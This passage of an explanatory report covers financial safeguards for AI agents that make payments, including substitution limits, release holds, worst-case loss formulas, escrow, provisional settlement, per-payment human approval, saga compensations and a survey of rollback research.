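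Suppose the owner limits substitutions by *amount*. The limit must be at least 12 units, because the largest payment may need a new payee. If it does, the hacker can send those 12 units to the old payee and send the three smaller payments, of 4 units each, to substitutes. All 24 units then go to the wrong people. If the owner instead limits substitutions by *number*, to one, the hacker can still misdirect the 12 units but only one of the smaller payments, so the worst loss is 16 units.

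No limit can improve on 16 here without blocking a plan the owner has approved. A plan that replaces the payee of one 4-unit payment is legitimate, and the service cannot tell it from the correct plan. In tests on other sets of payments, limiting the number gave a smaller gain, about 16% to 17% on one, 10% to 13% on another and under 3% on a third, but it did not reduce flexibility. Zheng and colleagues also show that the hacker can misdirect payments only if some fall due before the service can check the plan.

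### Holding payments before release

A delay helps only if the owner can use it to stop the payment. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that trades on a blockchain for its owner, Alice. Her wallet holds any trade above $10,000 for 64 blocks, about 13 minutes. If she revokes the agent's authority, the change becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes.

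The agent submits a $50,000 trade. If Alice revokes the agent's authority five blocks later, the revocation is final at block 25, and the wallet rejects the trade at block 64. If she waits until block 50, the revocation is final only at block 70, and the trade can go through first. The 13-minute delay therefore gives her about nine minutes to notice the problem. The paper's formal guarantee covers only a revocation sent before the waiting period begins, so a delay barely longer than the revocation time would leave a person almost no time to spot the mistake.

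With a $10,000 threshold, an agent could also make ten trades of $9,000 without any delay. The owner can prevent this by applying the threshold to the running total of the agent's trades.

### Calculating the maximum unrecoverable loss

An owner can estimate the worst-case loss before the agent starts. For each payment method, this is the most the agent can spend per minute, multiplied by the number of minutes until a halt takes effect, minus the amount the owner can count on recovering. That amount is zero for a wire, for example, because the payee's bank can refuse to return the money.

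Suppose the owner in this example needs 20 minutes to notice a fault and another five to shut the agent out of every account. The rates below are the limits the owner has set. For shares, the owner assumes a quick sale would lose at most 10%, somewhat more than the 6.9% Knight lost.

| Method | Limit per minute | Spent in 25 minutes | Sure to come back | Maximum unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
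| Wires | $10,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Stablecoins | $1,600 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Card, fully refundable bookings only | $400 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Shares | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $52,000 | $1,300,000 | $910,000 | $390,000 |

Now the owner adds a 30-minute delay to wires and stablecoin transfers. When the halt takes effect at minute 25, none of these payments has gone to the bank or the blockchain, so the owner can cancel them all, and the maximum loss falls to the $100,000 on shares. The hotel payment that Nandi and colleagues describe, by contrast, was already in flight.

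With a delay of *D* minutes, a spending rate *s*, a time to halt *T* and a recoverable share *b*, the loss for each method is

*s* × max(*T* − *D*, 0) × (1 − *b*).

The formula also shows that a delay prevents little of the loss when nobody is watching. If the agent runs for eight hours overnight, it can request $5,568,000 in wires and stablecoin transfers. The delay lets the owner cancel only the last 30 minutes' worth, $348,000, because the other $5,220,000 has already been sent. A combined cap of $50,000 a night on those two methods would limit the loss to that amount, however long the owner slept. The delay is still useful alongside the cap, because it can prevent the loss if the owner catches the fault quickly.

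Delays suit payments better than trades. An order to buy shares at the current price is out of date after 30 minutes, so the owner should limit the size of the position and the price instead. A $500,000 position limit would halve the table's loss on shares, to $50,000. The assumed 10% fall in price is the least reliable figure in the calculation, since a thinly traded stock could fall much further during a forced sale.

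The hold also has to be outside the agent's control, at the bank or in separate software. If the agent manages its own queue, a fault in the agent can release the payments early.

### Choosing a payment method that stays reversible

Changing the payment method can have much the same effect as a delay. If the agent pays suppliers through ACH and the bank sends its batch at noon, a payment requested at 9:20 remains cancellable for more than two hours. After the batch is sent, the five-day window for reversing certain errors still applies. However, ACH is slower than a wire, and some sellers will insist on a wire.

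A blockchain payment can go either directly to the seller or into *escrow*, where a third party or a program holds the money until the seller has done what was agreed. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes x402 payments of both kinds. Its escrow example uses the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where all jobs go through a single contract, so a serious flaw in that contract could affect every buyer and seller there.

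Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, set out a more detailed design from the company XDC AI, which has not yet measured a working version:

1. The seller reserves the goods or booking and quotes a price.
2. The agent's payment goes into escrow.
3. If the seller confirms the order by a deadline, the operator of the service releases the money.
4. If the seller does not confirm, the buyer takes the money back once the hold expires.

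The buyer can still challenge a payment after its release, typically within 24 hours for a shipped order or travel booking and 72 hours for an on-site service or an invoice. The contract allows refunds for at least 30 days by default, but the amount depends on the seller's terms. The hotel in item (d) would have confirmed the room, received its $1,200 and owed no refund. Escrow protects the buyer from a seller's failure to deliver rather than from an agent's mistaken order.

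### Provisional settlement

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, a proposal from the company Evolutionairy AI, try to deal with wrong orders. In their example, a user needs a 100-watt laptop charger for at most $60. The agent buys a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop, which delivers exactly what the agent ordered. The payment is within every limit, and the card network sees nothing to dispute.

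Under the proposal, the user's requirements go into a signed record before the purchase. Several checkers then compare the result with the record, and they must use evidence such as the manufacturer's specification, not the agent's own report of success. Settlement stays *provisional*, meaning reversible, until the evidence is strong enough, the checkers have resolved any disagreement and the appeal period has ended (24 hours in the proposal's main example). A routine purchase would settle immediately after one automatic check. Riskier purchases would require more checks, a longer wait and more collateral, and the riskiest would require a human arbiter and collateral for the full amount.

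De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that each of these safeguards has a drawback. Checks take time and computing power, while holds and collateral tie up the parties' cash. The proposal also works only with a payment system that permits a hold or reversal, so it can't use an ordinary wire.

It is also unclear why the shop should lose its $45 when it filled the order correctly. It is fairer to take the money from collateral posted by the agent's provider. In the main example, a coding agent takes on a $1,500 job and its provider deposits $500 as collateral. The agent fixes the bug but adds a component that the client had prohibited. The client pays $1,300 and keeps $200 to cover the cost of removing it.

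### Human approval for irreversible steps

The last safeguard for a payment that can't be undone is a person who approves it. Each approval should cover only one payment. *Janus* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that ties each approval to a particular transaction, action, destination and period, so an agent can't get approval for one payment and use it for another.

Frequent approval requests take up a lot of staff time. The class-based rule in the replay triggered about 1.6 requests per ordinary run. For a business with 1,000 runs a day, that would mean 1,600 requests, or more than 13 hours of work at 30 seconds each. People answering that many requests are unlikely to read them carefully. Even a few careful reviewers can miss a mistake, as when three people approved Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders. It makes more sense to require approval only for large or irreversible payments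 and to show the approver the payee, the amount and the reason.

### Compensating transactions

Many agent systems try to recover from errors with a method from databases called a *saga*, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. A saga divides a long task into smaller transactions and gives each one a compensating transaction that undoes its effect. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order.

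Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, then tries to buy a conference ticket and finds the conference is full. The system cancels the hotel and then the flight, which works if both bookings are refundable. If the flight isn't, the agent should have bought the conference ticket first and the flight last. Some newer systems likewise hold back irreversible steps until everything else has succeeded.

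A compensation is a new transaction and can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that a compensation needs its own permissions, so an owner who revokes all of the agent's access may also disable the program that was going to cancel a hotel booking. If a language model chooses the compensation, it may choose the wrong one or supply the wrong details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) identifies this weakness in an earlier system called SagaLLM.

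The method's deeper problem is that other people act on the first transaction before the compensation runs. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, an agent edited a document and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the changes preserved the colleague's paragraph. When both had edited the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

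A database test gave a similar result. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database's exact original state but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database with its original state would have shown complete success.

When a mistaken trade or payment is made, the later work that builds on it belongs to other businesses, such as a dealer that has hedged the trade, and there is often nothing to merge. Several agents in one firm can cause the same problem when one acts on another's mistake. If one agent books the wrong venue for $2,000 and another emails the address to 200 guests, cancelling the booking may recover the $2,000, but the guests will still have the wrong address. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists emails that can't be unsent and the overlapping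 actions of several agents among the open problems in undoing an agent's work.

### How rarely research on agents covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded or what resources it required.

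The 27 works also cover three abilities: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing effects in the outside world, such as payments. The last is the rarest, so almost certainly fewer than 27 of the works would help with a mistaken payment.

The survey does not cover all research, and it provides little information about commercial products, whose makers may not publish their recovery methods. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, which should have raised the number. An owner should therefore ask a vendor for test results before relying on an "undo" feature.

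### Who bears the risk of a delay

The objection to delays and reversible payments is that they protect the person who made the mistake at the recipient's expense. A seller waiting for its money needs more cash to operate. A seller whose payment can still be reversed may lose both the goods and the money because of an error by a customer's software.

The cost of waiting is usually small. A shop that sells $10,000 of goods a day and receives the money three days late always has $30,000 outstanding. At 10% interest, that costs $3,000 a year, less than 0.1% of its sales. A business with very little cash could still struggle to pay its staff during the delay. When paying an invoice, the payer can avoid the problem by having the agent send the instruction early. A supplier due to be paid on Friday loses nothing if a payment requested on Thursday waits for 30 minutes.

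Reversibility after payment is much harder to defend. The design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues limits the operator's risk partly by withholding a share of each seller's income and delaying the rest, so sellers help fund refunds in advance. But if the operator's own delay lets a buyer reclaim the money after the seller has confirmed the order, the operator has to pay the seller.

The better reply to the objection is to put the cost on the side that chose to use an agent. A hold before release does this because the recipient never receives money it might have to return. Collateral from the agent's provider also does this. Long provisional settlement without such collateral leaves the objection largely unanswered, since an honest seller would bear the risk of errors by its customers' software.
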